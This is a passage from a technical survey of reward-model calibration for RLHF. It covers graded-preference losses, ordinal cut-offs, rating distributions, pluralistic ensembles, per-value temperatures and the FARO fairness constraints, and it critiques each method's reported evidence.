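
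The method takes an overrated chatbot O and a reference chatbot R and works out from their Elo ratings how often people should prefer O:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of R − rating of O)/400))

It then looks for an offset to add to all of O's scores so that the average preference probability over many prompts equals this rate. If O's rating is 100 points lower, its expected win rate is 36%, which corresponds to a margin of −0.58. A reward model that gives O a probability of 0.8 on every prompt has a margin of 1.39, so the offset is −1.96. The offset is added to O's response whether it comes first or second, so it preserves order symmetry.

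This post-processing works only if the system knows which chatbot wrote each response. The researchers therefore used the corrected scores to pick the winning response on 20,000 prompts and trained the reward model further on those labels. They did this for five reward models, with a version of Google's Gemma 2 as the overrated chatbot and GPT-4o-mini as the reference. Scores on the benchmark RM-Bench rose by 0.74 points on average. The largest gain in the chat category was 5.2 points, for a Skywork model, which had overrated Gemma the most. The model with the smallest initial bias got slightly worse overall. Further training on uncorrected labels changed the scores little, so the gains came mainly from the offset.

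*CHARM* comes closer to calibration in the probability sense, because it compares the model's probabilities with a rate based on human votes. But it matches only one average for one pair of chatbots. A reward model could average 36% by giving O that probability on every prompt, or by giving it a probability of 1 on 36% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the offset doesn't distinguish between these cases. The expected rate may also be wrong for the prompts used in the correction, because the Arena's voters judged answers to their own prompts.

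The retraining step may then undo some of the benefit. It keeps only the winner of each corrected comparison, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label. The labels also follow one scoring rule with no disagreement between judges, so a model that learns this rule well can keep lowering its loss by widening its margins. The retrained reward models did match Arena win rates more closely across 24 chatbots, but a win rate is an average over prompts, and the match can improve while the probabilities for individual pairs become overconfident.

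## Training reward models to state preference strength

Recalibration can stretch or shrink a reward model's margins, but it can't add information the model never received. Some of that information goes unused in the training data. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer a response, and several may judge the same pair. Training on these strength ratings or on the annotators' disagreements can change which pairs get large margins.

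### Losses that use graded labels

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia collected grades of preference strength. Annotators could say that one of two responses was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or that neither was valid, but they could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, rounded the result, and dropped the pair if even these three were far apart. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.49 for the raw grades to 0.88 for the cleaned ones. But the cleaning also removes much of the disagreement that shows how contested a pair is.

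Developers have fed grades into the Bradley-Terry loss in several ways. Write σ for the logistic function, m for the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and g for a number attached to the grade, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". Then

margin loss = −log σ(m − g)

scaled loss = −g × log σ(m)

soft-label loss = −q × log σ(m) − (1 − q) × log σ(−m)

The margin loss, which Meta used in *Llama 2* (2023), trains the reward model to score the chosen response further above the rejected one when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, counts a strong preference as if it occurred several times. The soft-label loss turns each grade into a target probability q, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better".

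The three losses lead to different probabilities. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer response A on many similar pairs, the rest prefer B, and everyone gives the same grade. Minimising each loss gives the following probabilities for A.

| Loss | Every grade is "slightly better" | Every grade is "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Margin | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Scaled | 0.75 | 0.75 |
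| Soft label | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The margin loss makes the model overconfident by design. When annotators disagree, the loss requires each annotator's preferred response to lead by a margin, and the resulting score gap overstates the majority's preference. Consistent with this, *Llama 2* reports that in Meta's tests the margin term improved accuracy on clearly separable pairs but pushed scores towards two extremes, and larger margins pushed them further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the term because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

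The scaled loss keeps the right probability only when annotators on both sides use the same grades. Suppose 60% of annotators call A much better, with a weight of 3, and 40% call B slightly better, with a weight of 1. A's weighted share is then 1.8 out of 2.2, and the model learns a probability of 0.82. This is too high as a forecast of A's share of the votes, but it reflects how much the choice matters to people, which vote counts don't measure.

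The methods also differ on pairs where everyone prefers the same response, for example because the other contains an obvious spelling mistake or a dangerous medical mistake. The ordinary, margin and scaled losses all keep falling as the margin grows, so none of them sets a definite strength for either pair. Soft labels give each pair a definite best margin, which is 1.1 for the spelling mistake if everyone calls the difference slight and 2.9 for the medical mistake if everyone calls it large. These numbers depend entirely on the probabilities that the developer assigned to the grades.

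On RewardBench, a benchmark that measures only ranking, Wang and colleagues found little difference between the losses. Reward models with 70 billion parameters scored 91.5 with the ordinary loss, 91.5 with the margin loss and 92.7 with the scaled loss. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. Wang and colleagues also used their best reward model to train a language model that scored 85.0 on the chat benchmark Arena Hard, the top result at the time, but this doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the data and the training algorithm. Nvidia kept the scaled loss for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

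Margins can also be computed without asking annotators for them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated a preference strength for each pair and used it as the margin. On the strongest preferences, the margin alone brought only minor gains and worked better when combined with soft labels. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) set the margin from the reward model's own confidence and reported better accuracy and downstream results. Such a margin could also amplify any overconfidence the model already has.

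### Learning the cut-offs between grades

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that none of these losses follows from a theory of how people assign grades, and that developers have to pick the numbers by hand. They replace the losses with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that an annotator perceives the true margin plus random noise. Cut-offs divide the possible margins into ranges, one for each grade, and the annotator reports the grade whose range contains the perceived margin. The model learns the cut-offs and the scores together.

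If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability of a grade whose range runs from a lower to an upper cut-off is

P(grade) = σ(upper cut-off − m) − σ(lower cut-off − m)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the grade that the annotator gave. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirror images below zero. For a margin of 1, the probability of "slightly better" is

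σ(1.5 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1) = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24

The same calculation gives 0.26 for "better", 0.12 for "much better", 0.20 for a tie, and a combined 0.18 for the grades that favour the other response. With only two grades and one cut-off at zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The example also shows how dropping ties affects a calibration test. The noisy margin is above zero with probability σ(1) = 0.73, the usual Bradley-Terry figure. But among annotators who report a preference, 77% (0.62 out of 0.80) favour the first response. A correct model would therefore look slightly underconfident on data without ties.

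Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the cut-offs must be symmetric around zero if swapping the two responses reverses the grades. In 10 of 12 comparisons, imposing this symmetry gave higher average benchmark scores than learning each cut-off separately.

If the model already places every training pair in the right range, multiplying all scores and cut-offs by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so they can grow without limit. The researchers prevent this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared cut-offs. Scores and cut-offs grew throughout training in their runs without the penalty but settled in the runs with it. However, the penalty also affects how confident the model is. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked, depending on the base model and dataset, and the researchers selected checkpoints by ranking accuracy, which doesn't depend on scale. The procedure therefore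 doesn't guarantee that the final scale gives probabilities that match observed frequencies.

They trained reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. On HelpSteer3 validation pairs, a Llama model with symmetric cut-offs predicted the exact preference level, out of seven including ties, about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. The method's advantage in ranking is less consistent than the paper suggests. Across two benchmarks, three base models and two datasets, it beat the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in 7 of 12 comparisons of average score, each based on a single training run.

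A test with corrupted labels suggests that such benchmarks barely measure preference strength. When the researchers randomly moved every training grade one level up or down, the RewardBench score was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. This is evidence of robustness, as the researchers say, but it also means that a model can lose much of the fine detail in its grades with almost no change in the score that most developers look at. Replacing half the grades with random ones lowered the score to 0.757.

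### Cut-offs learned jointly or fitted afterwards

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests, in an appendix, whether developers can train a reward model in the usual way and add the cut-offs later by post-processing. The researchers trained Llama models on HelpSteer2 for five passes with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. They froze each model, computed its margins on the training pairs, and fitted six cut-offs by minimising the same ordinal loss. The comparison model learned its scores and cut-offs together.

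The last row of the table, added here for comparison, shows how well a rule that calls every pair a tie would do if the test pairs follow the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

| Training loss | Cut-offs | Within one level, training pairs | Exact grade, test pairs | Within one level, test pairs | Average error in levels, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
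| Scaled | Fitted afterwards | 69.3% | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin | Fitted afterwards | 77.8% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft label | Fitted afterwards | 51.6% | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Ordinal | Learned jointly | 95.7% | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| None (always a tie) | None | about 55% | about 22% | about 55% | about 1.4 |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting cut-offs after training can't recover the detail that joint training finds. We should expect some loss, because cut-offs always assign higher grades to larger margins. If a frozen model gives a margin of 2 to a pair that people call slightly different and a margin of 1 to a pair they call very different, no choice of cut-offs grades both pairs correctly. Joint training can correct the margins themselves.

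However, the frozen models did worse than a rule that ignores the responses, so this limit cannot fully explain the result. One likely cause is that the researchers fitted the cut-offs to the models' training pairs. A model that has memorised its training pairs separates them far more cleanly than new ones, so cut-offs fitted to those margins will be badly placed for the test set. Recalibration normally uses held-out pairs for this reason. The fit also had no temperature, so it could move the cut-offs but not rescale the margins, even though the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in the same paper made ranking errors with margins of up to 20.

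Joint training beat this way of adding cut-offs by 24 percentage points on 448 test pairs, far more than chance would explain. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain with held-out pairs and a fitted temperature, but repeating the experiment with those changes would take little compute. Even on the training pairs, where the choice of data did no harm, the joint model predicted the exact grade 60% of the time and the best frozen model 29%. This gap is better evidence that the margins differ in substance, although memorisation probably inflates the joint model's score here too.

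The paper also describes its ordinal model as better calibrated, on different grounds, because its mistakes are less confident. When an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the wrong response 3.8 higher on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordinal model. The ordinal model also made fewer errors, 282 compared with 433. But dividing all the ordinary model's margins by 7.6 would also reduce its average margin on wrongly ranked pairs to 0.5, without any learning from grades. It would shrink the margins on correct pairs by the same factor, and the paper doesn't compare stated probabilities with how often they came true. The researchers argue that less confident mistakes should help reinforcement learning, but they did not train a language model with their rewards.

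### Distributions over quality ratings

Grades describe pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead gives each response its own distribution over quality ratings from 1 to 9. The language model reads the prompt and response, and the probabilities that it assigns to the nine digits as its next output, rescaled to add up to 1, become the distribution. If the two ratings are independent draws, the probability that the chosen response has the higher rating is

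P(chosen above rejected) = sum over ratings s of P(chosen gets s) × P(rejected gets less than s)

Training maximises the logarithm of this probability. A single comparison pushes the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, much as it widens the margin in the Bradley-Terry model. The paper shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case, in which every response's quality has the same bell-like distribution, shifted by that response's score.

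Equal ratings count for neither response. If two responses each have a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of a 7, each is rated higher than the other only 25% of the time, and they tie the remaining 50%. A developer has to divide that 50% between them to read the result as a preference probability.

Distributions can represent preferences that single scores can't, such as cycles. Suppose A gets ratings of 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, B gets 1, 6 and 8, and C gets 3, 5 and 7. Then A outscores B in five of the nine possible pairs of ratings, and B outscores C and C outscores A equally often. No Bradley-Terry model can represent this cycle. In use, though, the method reduces each distribution to its average, which is 5 for all three responses, so they would tie in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

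A second training step uses individual responses labelled "bad", "normal" or "good", mostly by AI with some manual correction. It concentrates the probability for bad responses on ratings 1 to 3, for normal ones on 4 to 6, and for good ones on 7 to 9. In a simple version of this step, once a good response is in the top range and a normal one is in the middle range, the loss no longer distinguishes a 7 from a 9, so training stalls. The final version, region flooding tuning, widens the set of rating pairs that count as correct, so that training again moves ratings towards the ends of each range.

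The paper reports the following RewardBench results for models with 32 billion parameters trained on 130,000 public comparisons. For these results, the nine ratings are merged into the three quality tiers.

| Model | Accuracy on the tier test | ECE on the tier test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| After training on comparisons | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| After region flooding tuning | 90.90% | 5.18% |

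These ECEs measure whether responses a model rates as 90% likely to be good are good 90% of the time, so they aren't comparable with pairwise ECEs. They also favour the last model, because it is the only one trained on the tiers that the test measures.

ECE may have fallen more because the model became more accurate than because it got better at estimating its uncertainty. A model that was always 95% confident would have an ECE of about 25% at the first accuracy in the table, 14% at the second and 4% at the third, which is close to the reported values. A reliability diagram would show which explanation is right. Although calibration on tiers improved, the tuning lowered this model's accuracy on the ordinary pairs in RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. It raised accuracy on PPE-Correctness, a set of tasks with checkable answers, from 66.1% to 67.3%.

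The evidence for practical use comes from choosing among existing responses. On 500 role-playing prompts with five to ten responses each, a 7-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model ranked a good response first 51.2% of the time. A version with a margin term did so 53.4% of the time, the rating model 54.1%, and the tuned rating model 55.8%. The gain is modest, and it comes from better ranking, since choosing the top response depends only on order. The paper gives no results for a language model trained on these rewards.

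### Disagreement as a sign of strength

Annotators' own grades may be a poor guide to how strong their preferences are. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested other signals, including how quickly people answered and how much annotators agreed with each other. They assume only that a stronger signal tends to mean a stronger preference within a suitable group, such as one annotator's answers. They don't assume that any signal measures strength on a fixed scale, because a response time that is quick for one annotator may be slow for another.

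The method therefore ranks comparisons, whereas ordinary training ranks responses. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial entry with a fixed margin of 0 at the bottom. It then fits the reward model so that the Plackett-Luce formula makes this order likely. For margins of 2, 1 and 0.5, the probability of the correct order is

e²/(e² + e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.18

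The model learns which response won from the entry at 0, since a negative margin would fall below it, and learns which wins were clear from the order of the other entries. With one comparison per group, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix in pairs that have no strength signal.

Kaufmann and colleagues evaluate their method by the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted margins. Doubling every predicted margin leaves this correlation unchanged, so a model can score perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities. This is acceptable for reinforcement learning, where adjusting the drift penalty β can compensate for a common factor. The measure also ignores which response won, so it should be reported alongside accuracy, since a model that ranked every pair backwards could score 1. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched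 an ordinary model's results with 61% to 83% as much data.

On real text, the results depended on how preference strength was measured. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and repeated every experiment 30 times. Ranking comparisons by agreement among the four raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by stated strength, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which chance could explain. Stated strength may have helped less partly because its two grades gave the model fewer comparisons to rank. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in reasons and ratings.

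Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies for three simulated robots and a driving task, using each task's true reward to supply the strength signal. Policies trained with the new reward models generally behaved better, but each setting had only five runs and the differences were often within the margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues leave language models to future work, and Thies and colleagues leave open how miscalibrated reward models affect the language models trained on them.

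### Ensembles that match the split among annotators

If 70% of annotators prefer A, a Bradley-Terry model can represent this with a margin of 0.85. Reinforcement learning may then erase the disagreement: with two equally common responses and β = 0.1, the trained model would write A 99.98% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes preserving the disagreement by training several reward functions, each used to produce a separate language model.

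Each reward function votes for the response it scores higher, and the size of its margin doesn't count. The ensemble's probability is the weighted share of votes:

ensemble probability = sum of the weights of the reward functions that score A above B

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this share equals the share of annotators who prefer A, for every prompt and every pair of responses. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares. Pairwise calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration, which can hold on average over many different pairs. An ensemble can still achieve it where a single score fails. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, three equally weighted reward functions match the annotators' shares exactly on every pair.

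Finding such an ensemble is hard in general. Halpern and colleagues consider a single prompt with a finite number of responses, where the developer knows the exact split of opinion on every pair. A perfect ensemble then exists, and its size need only grow with the square of the number of responses. But no algorithm can find one in reasonable (polynomial) time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They prove this by showing that such an algorithm could also solve a ranking problem already known to be hard.

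An approximate ensemble can be small. Suppose a developer could draw k annotators at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward function. The share of them who prefer A would differ from the population's share p by an expected squared error of

p × (1 − p) / k, which is at most 1 / (4k)

For a population of any size, some ensemble of 25 reward functions therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1 in the probability. The ensemble size needed for an average squared error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. The argument proves that a small ensemble exists but doesn't show how to build it, because nobody observes an annotator's opinion on every possible pair.

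For practical training, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the observed shares of votes, using squared error.
2. Subtract the ensemble's current probability from the observed share on each pair.
3. Train another reward model on these remaining errors, starting from the same language model.
4. Add it to the ensemble and choose all the weights again to minimise the error.

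Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the error on validation data stops improving or the ensemble reaches a set size. The procedure needs several labels per pair but not the annotators' identities or any predefined groups. It is not guaranteed to find the best ensemble.

They trained ensembles of eight models, each based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six. This benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. A single reward function must give one response all the weight, so if a share s of annotators choose the more popular response, its squared error is at least (1 − s)². A model that predicted 0.5 for every pair would have an error of (s − 0.5)². Averaged over pairs, the second error is smaller than the first by 0.75 minus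 the average of s, so the constant prediction beats the benchmark whenever that average is below 0.75.

| Dataset | Pairs | Labels per pair | Average share choosing the popular response | Advantage of always saying 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | −0.09 |

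An ensemble of two equally weighted reward functions with opposite rankings assigns a probability of 0.5 to every pair. This ensemble is useless, but it would comfortably beat the benchmark on MultiPref. The result on Reddit TL;DR, a set of summaries, is more convincing because an ensemble has to capture some information about people's preferences to beat the benchmark there. A Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares would be a better comparison, since a single score per response can express a probability of 0.7.

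The small number of labels also makes it hard to tell how close the best ensemble is to perfect. With four annotators and a true split of 70 to 30, the observed share varies so much that even a perfect ensemble would have a measured squared error of about 0.05. Every ensemble's error includes this same amount, so it doesn't affect which one looks best.

To check whether the reward functions differed, the researchers had each of them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were distinct, though most similar on Reddit TL;DR, and different models often ranked different responses first. The researchers used choosing the best of 100 responses as a substitute for training a language model on each reward function. In principle, if a system picks one of its language models at random for each request, with the same weights as in the ensemble, 70% of the answers follow the majority's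 taste even when each language model is fully optimised to produce its own preferred response. To get this benefit, the developer has to train and run several language models.

As with other forms of pairwise calibration, matching people's preferences between every pair of responses doesn't guarantee matching their favourites among three or more. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say overcoming it would require people to rank larger sets of responses.

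### A temperature for each value

Halpern and colleagues avoid sorting preferences into groups. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, do the opposite and group preferences by the value behind them, such as "justice and rights" or "wisdom and knowledge". For each value they learn a temperature u during training, and the preference probability becomes

σ((r(A) − r(B)) / u)

The model learns a vector for each value and adds this vector to its representation of the text, so the scores also depend on the value. If several values apply to a pair, the model averages their vectors and their temperatures.

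They tested the method on Anthropic's human comparisons, about 169,000 pairs, using existing annotations that link the pairs to seven values. For each value, they sorted predictions into ten bins and fitted a straight line to the observed frequencies. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 indicate calibration, and a slope above 1 indicates underconfidence.

| Method | Average slope | Spread of slopes between values | Average intercept | Ranking accuracy |
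|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of values | 1.13 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 61% |
| Separate output layer for each value | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 63% |
| Learned numbers and temperature for each value | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 64% |

Separate output layers achieve most of the improvement without temperatures, so the temperatures' contribution is small or at least unproven. The paper's tests of individual components don't show how much the temperatures contribute, because they cover other tasks and remove other parts of the method. A straight line can also miss errors that curve the reliability plot without changing its overall slope.

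The results don't show that learning these temperatures during training is better than fitting them afterwards. Both approaches require knowing which value applies to each pair. Parappan and Henao suggest that users could state their reasons or pick a value from a list, which is more plausible for a personal assistant than for a reward model that scores millions of responses in training.

They did not train a language model on these rewards either. Developers who did would have to divide each score by its temperature first. Otherwise, the correction would improve only the reported probabilities.

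## Building fairness constraints into reward training

The training methods in the previous section aim for the right preference strength but don't require a reward model to treat groups alike. Choi and colleagues propose Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO) to meet all three demands at once. FARO keeps ordinary yes-or-no labels and adds to the log loss a penalty for differences between groups.

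### Why intervene during training

Developers could filter or rebalance the preference data before training. Choi and colleagues object that this takes an extra pass over the data and guarantees little, because a model trained on balanced data can still treat groups unequally. They also point out that thresholds set after training are limited to what one fixed set of scores allows.

A further reason, specific to reward models, is that reinforcement learning never applies a cut-off, so a bias in the scores passes straight into the language model. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports this for image generation, where optimizing a generator against existing reward models measurably shifted the demographics of the people in its images. The bias may also come from training. Song and colleagues found similar patterns of scores across academic disciplines in most of their eight reward models. They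 suspect that similar training data and methods are the cause, though the topics of the abstracts could also explain the similarity.

In-processing also has a practical advantage over group temperatures and group cut-offs, because developers may need group labels only for the training pairs. This is true in the simplest of FARO's three settings, where the reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input. In the other two, the model also receives the user's attributes, either as labels or as a description that a language model infers from the prompt.

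These are good reasons to want a fairer reward model from the start. But recalibration is a form of post-processing that can correct miscalibration. The paper's argument that post-processing can't do this, because it only adjusts decision thresholds, applies only to threshold methods. Choi and colleagues also list calibration among the safeguards that FARO should complement, not replace.

### The objective

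FARO looks for the reward model that minimizes

log loss + sum over constraints of λ × (gap − tolerance)

Each gap is a difference between two groups, and the tolerance is the largest difference the developer accepts. The penalty weight λ is never negative, and the algorithm raises it as long as the gap exceeds the tolerance.

FARO compares groups by the average preference probability of the chosen response in each group, a smooth stand-in for ranking accuracy that responds to every change in the margins. Gradient descent can't use the difference in ranking accuracy itself, because its slope is zero nearly everywhere: a tiny change in the scores almost never changes which response ranks higher.

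The number of comparisons grows quickly if every group is compared with every other. Three genders and three kinds of employment make nine groups and 36 pairs. FARO picks one group as a reference and compares the other eight with it, which takes 16 constraints because each gap needs a limit in both directions. This loosens the requirement somewhat, since two groups that are each within 0.05 of the reference can be 0.10 apart.

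The worked example from the fairness section shows the penalty's effect. Groups A and B are equally large, and 90% of annotators in A and 60% in B pick the more popular response. The results below come from minimizing the objective by hand for three values of λ, with a penalty on A's lead over B.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of the popular response in A | In B | Parity gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
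| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The log loss alone would make the model calibrated in both groups, but here the penalty makes it less calibrated because parity and calibration conflict. If FARO improves calibration in practice, it must be because the unconstrained model was already miscalibrated. For example, an overconfident network might benefit from a penalty that happens to shrink its largest margins, but the objective is not designed to do this.

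Methods that train a language model directly on comparisons can use the same penalty. They calculate the reward margin from how much more likely each response is under the trained model than under the starting model.

### The algorithm

FARO alternates between training the reward model and adjusting the penalties:

1. Set every λ to 0.
2. Train a reward model from a random start, with the penalties fixed, until the objective has almost stopped changing.
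3. Measure the gaps. Change each λ by a step size times (gap − tolerance), keeping it between 0 and a cap R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then average the parameters of the T reward models.

In the example, with a tolerance of 0.02 and a step size of 1, the first round produces a gap of 0.30, and λ rises to 0.28. The next model has a smaller gap, so λ rises by less. λ settles when the gap reaches the tolerance. Each round is a full training run, so ten rounds take roughly ten times the computation of training an ordinary reward model.

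The averaging in step 4 is a weak point because two networks that start from different random parameters can learn the same task with different internal arrangements, and averaging their parameters may produce a model that does the task badly. The risk is smaller if only the output layer that produces the score starts at random. An earlier draft by Choi and colleagues avoids the problem by letting developers instead keep the single model that does best on validation data.

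### What the constraints ask for

The demographic-parity version limits the smooth gap itself. The other two versions differ from what their names suggest.

In the draft, equalized odds compares groups among pairs with the same human label. Since the chosen response always comes first, every label is 1, and the constraint reduces to demographic parity. The February 2026 version splits the pairs by whether the reward model ranks them correctly, but this criterion doesn't require equal accuracy across groups. The overconfident model in the fairness section had no gap on it, although the model ranked 90% of pairs correctly in group A and 60% in group B. A reward model that makes more ranking errors when users write in a dialect could also pass.

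Counterfactual fairness in FARO means parity within strata, such as users of the same age. The draft sometimes calls it "conditional fairness", which is a better name because the constraint involves no causal question. Demir and colleagues do test for a causal effect. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, kept those with no demographic wording to swap, and scored each one under both versions of the prompt, so any difference in score must come from the change in the prompt. FARO's constraint would miss any such effect on the preference probabilities that averages out within a group.

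### The evidence on census data

The only published calibration results for FARO come from ACSEmployment, a task in which a model uses US census survey data to predict whether a person has a job. The task involves no preference pairs or text. Choi and colleagues compare three versions of FARO with an unconstrained classifier and a version with fair thresholds, which they call Fair-Bayes.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Gap within strata |
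|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.877 ± 0.019 | 0.115 ± 0.007 | 0.037 ± 0.026 | 0.112 ± 0.132 | 0.062 ± 0.021 |
| Fair thresholds | 0.879 ± 0.014 | 0.109 ± 0.006 | 0.026 ± 0.021 | 0.109 ± 0.105 | 0.063 ± 0.027 |
| FARO, demographic parity | 0.889 ± 0.013 | 0.105 ± 0.004 | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 0.111 ± 0.071 | 0.047 ± 0.021 |
| FARO, equalized odds | 0.884 ± 0.019 | 0.114 ± 0.005 | 0.012 ± 0.010 | 0.073 ± 0.037 | 0.067 ± 0.026 |
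| FARO, counterfactual | 0.884 ± 0.016 | 0.105 ± 0.009 | 0.018 ± 0.010 | 0.105 ± 0.066 | 0.042 ± 0.008 |

Each version of FARO has the smallest gap on the criterion it was trained for, and the parity version cuts the parity gap by about four fifths. None of the versions loses accuracy, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The unconstrained model's F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, is only 0.518. If that score refers to the positive class, as is usual, at most about 19% of the cases can be positive, so always predicting the negative outcome would be right at least 81% of the time.

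The calibration results are much weaker. The parity version has the best ECE, 0.010 below the unconstrained model's, but their ranges overlap slightly (0.101 to 0.109 for the parity version and 0.108 to 0.122 for the unconstrained model). The equalized-odds version barely differs from the unconstrained model. The parity version's improvement could still be real despite the overlap. If the spreads are standard deviations over five independent runs, the difference of 0.010 is about 2.8 standard errors and probably not chance, but with three runs it could easily be chance.

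Even if the improvement is real, it is small. An ECE of 0.105 is still above 0.1, which Thies and colleagues give as an example of a clear failure on preference pairs. The maximum calibration error falls from 0.484 to about 0.44, so at least one bin remains badly miscalibrated under every method. The comparison also omits the natural baseline, a temperature or isotonic curve fitted to held-out data.

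Moving cut-offs can't change the ECE, yet in the threshold row the ECE falls from 0.115 to 0.109, and the spread of the maximum calibration error shrinks from 0.064 to 0.006. So this row can't be the first row's model evaluated on the same cases with only the cut-offs changed. Choi and colleagues may have trained a separate model that also used group membership, evaluated the two methods on different splits of the data, or computed the ECE from scores that the method had already shifted. They don't explain the change, and they present the row as evidence that post-processing fails to improve calibration.

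Whatever the cause, it changed the ECE by 0.006 without any fairness constraint in training, which is more than half of FARO's best improvement. The same cause might account for part of FARO's improvement, so the table can't show that building fairness into training calibrates a model better than post-processing does. It does show that FARO reduced its target gaps without making an already poor calibration worse.

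The thresholds also left a parity gap of 0.026, compared with 0.007 for FARO. This is larger than one would expect, since Cruz and Hardt found that well-chosen thresholds matched every constrained method on tabular data. The researchers may have allowed the thresholds a looser tolerance or applied them to a poorer model. A fair test would compare the methods' accuracy at the same permitted gap.

### The tests on language models

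For text, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preference pairs with information about the people who supplied them. They built the reward models on three small language models, Gemma-2-2B, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to expose stereotypes. Some questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't settle the answer. One example describes a man with a stack of papers and a man in a wheelchair entering a lawyer's office, and asks who was unable to understand the discussion. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The option the reward model scored highest counted as its answer.

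A second test used HolisticBias, whose prompts mention many identities. The language model wrote ten responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and a separate classifier rated its toxicity. The table gives the average toxicity of these picks divided by the average for responses taken directly from the language model. Lower is better for both measures.

| | Original model | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds | FARO, counterfactual |
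|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias score, Gemma | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| BBQ bias score, Phi | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| BBQ bias score, Qwen | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| HolisticBias toxicity ratio, Gemma | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| HolisticBias toxicity ratio, Phi | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| HolisticBias toxicity ratio, Qwen | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all nine cases, most for Gemma under demographic parity. The score is the share of wrong answers multiplied by how far they lean towards the stereotype. Gemma's share of wrong answers hardly changed, so those answers must have leaned less towards the stereotype. Applying the formula to the overall figures implies that about 70% of Gemma's wrong answers followed the stereotype before and about 59% after. Accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 percentage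 points on ambiguous questions, and by no more than 2 points on questions with a definite answer.

On questions with a definite answer, the bias scores were already close to zero, the score for no bias. For Gemma and Qwen, they moved slightly further from zero under all three constraints. These changes are too small to matter much, but the paper marks lower scores as better, which would count a more negative score as an improvement.

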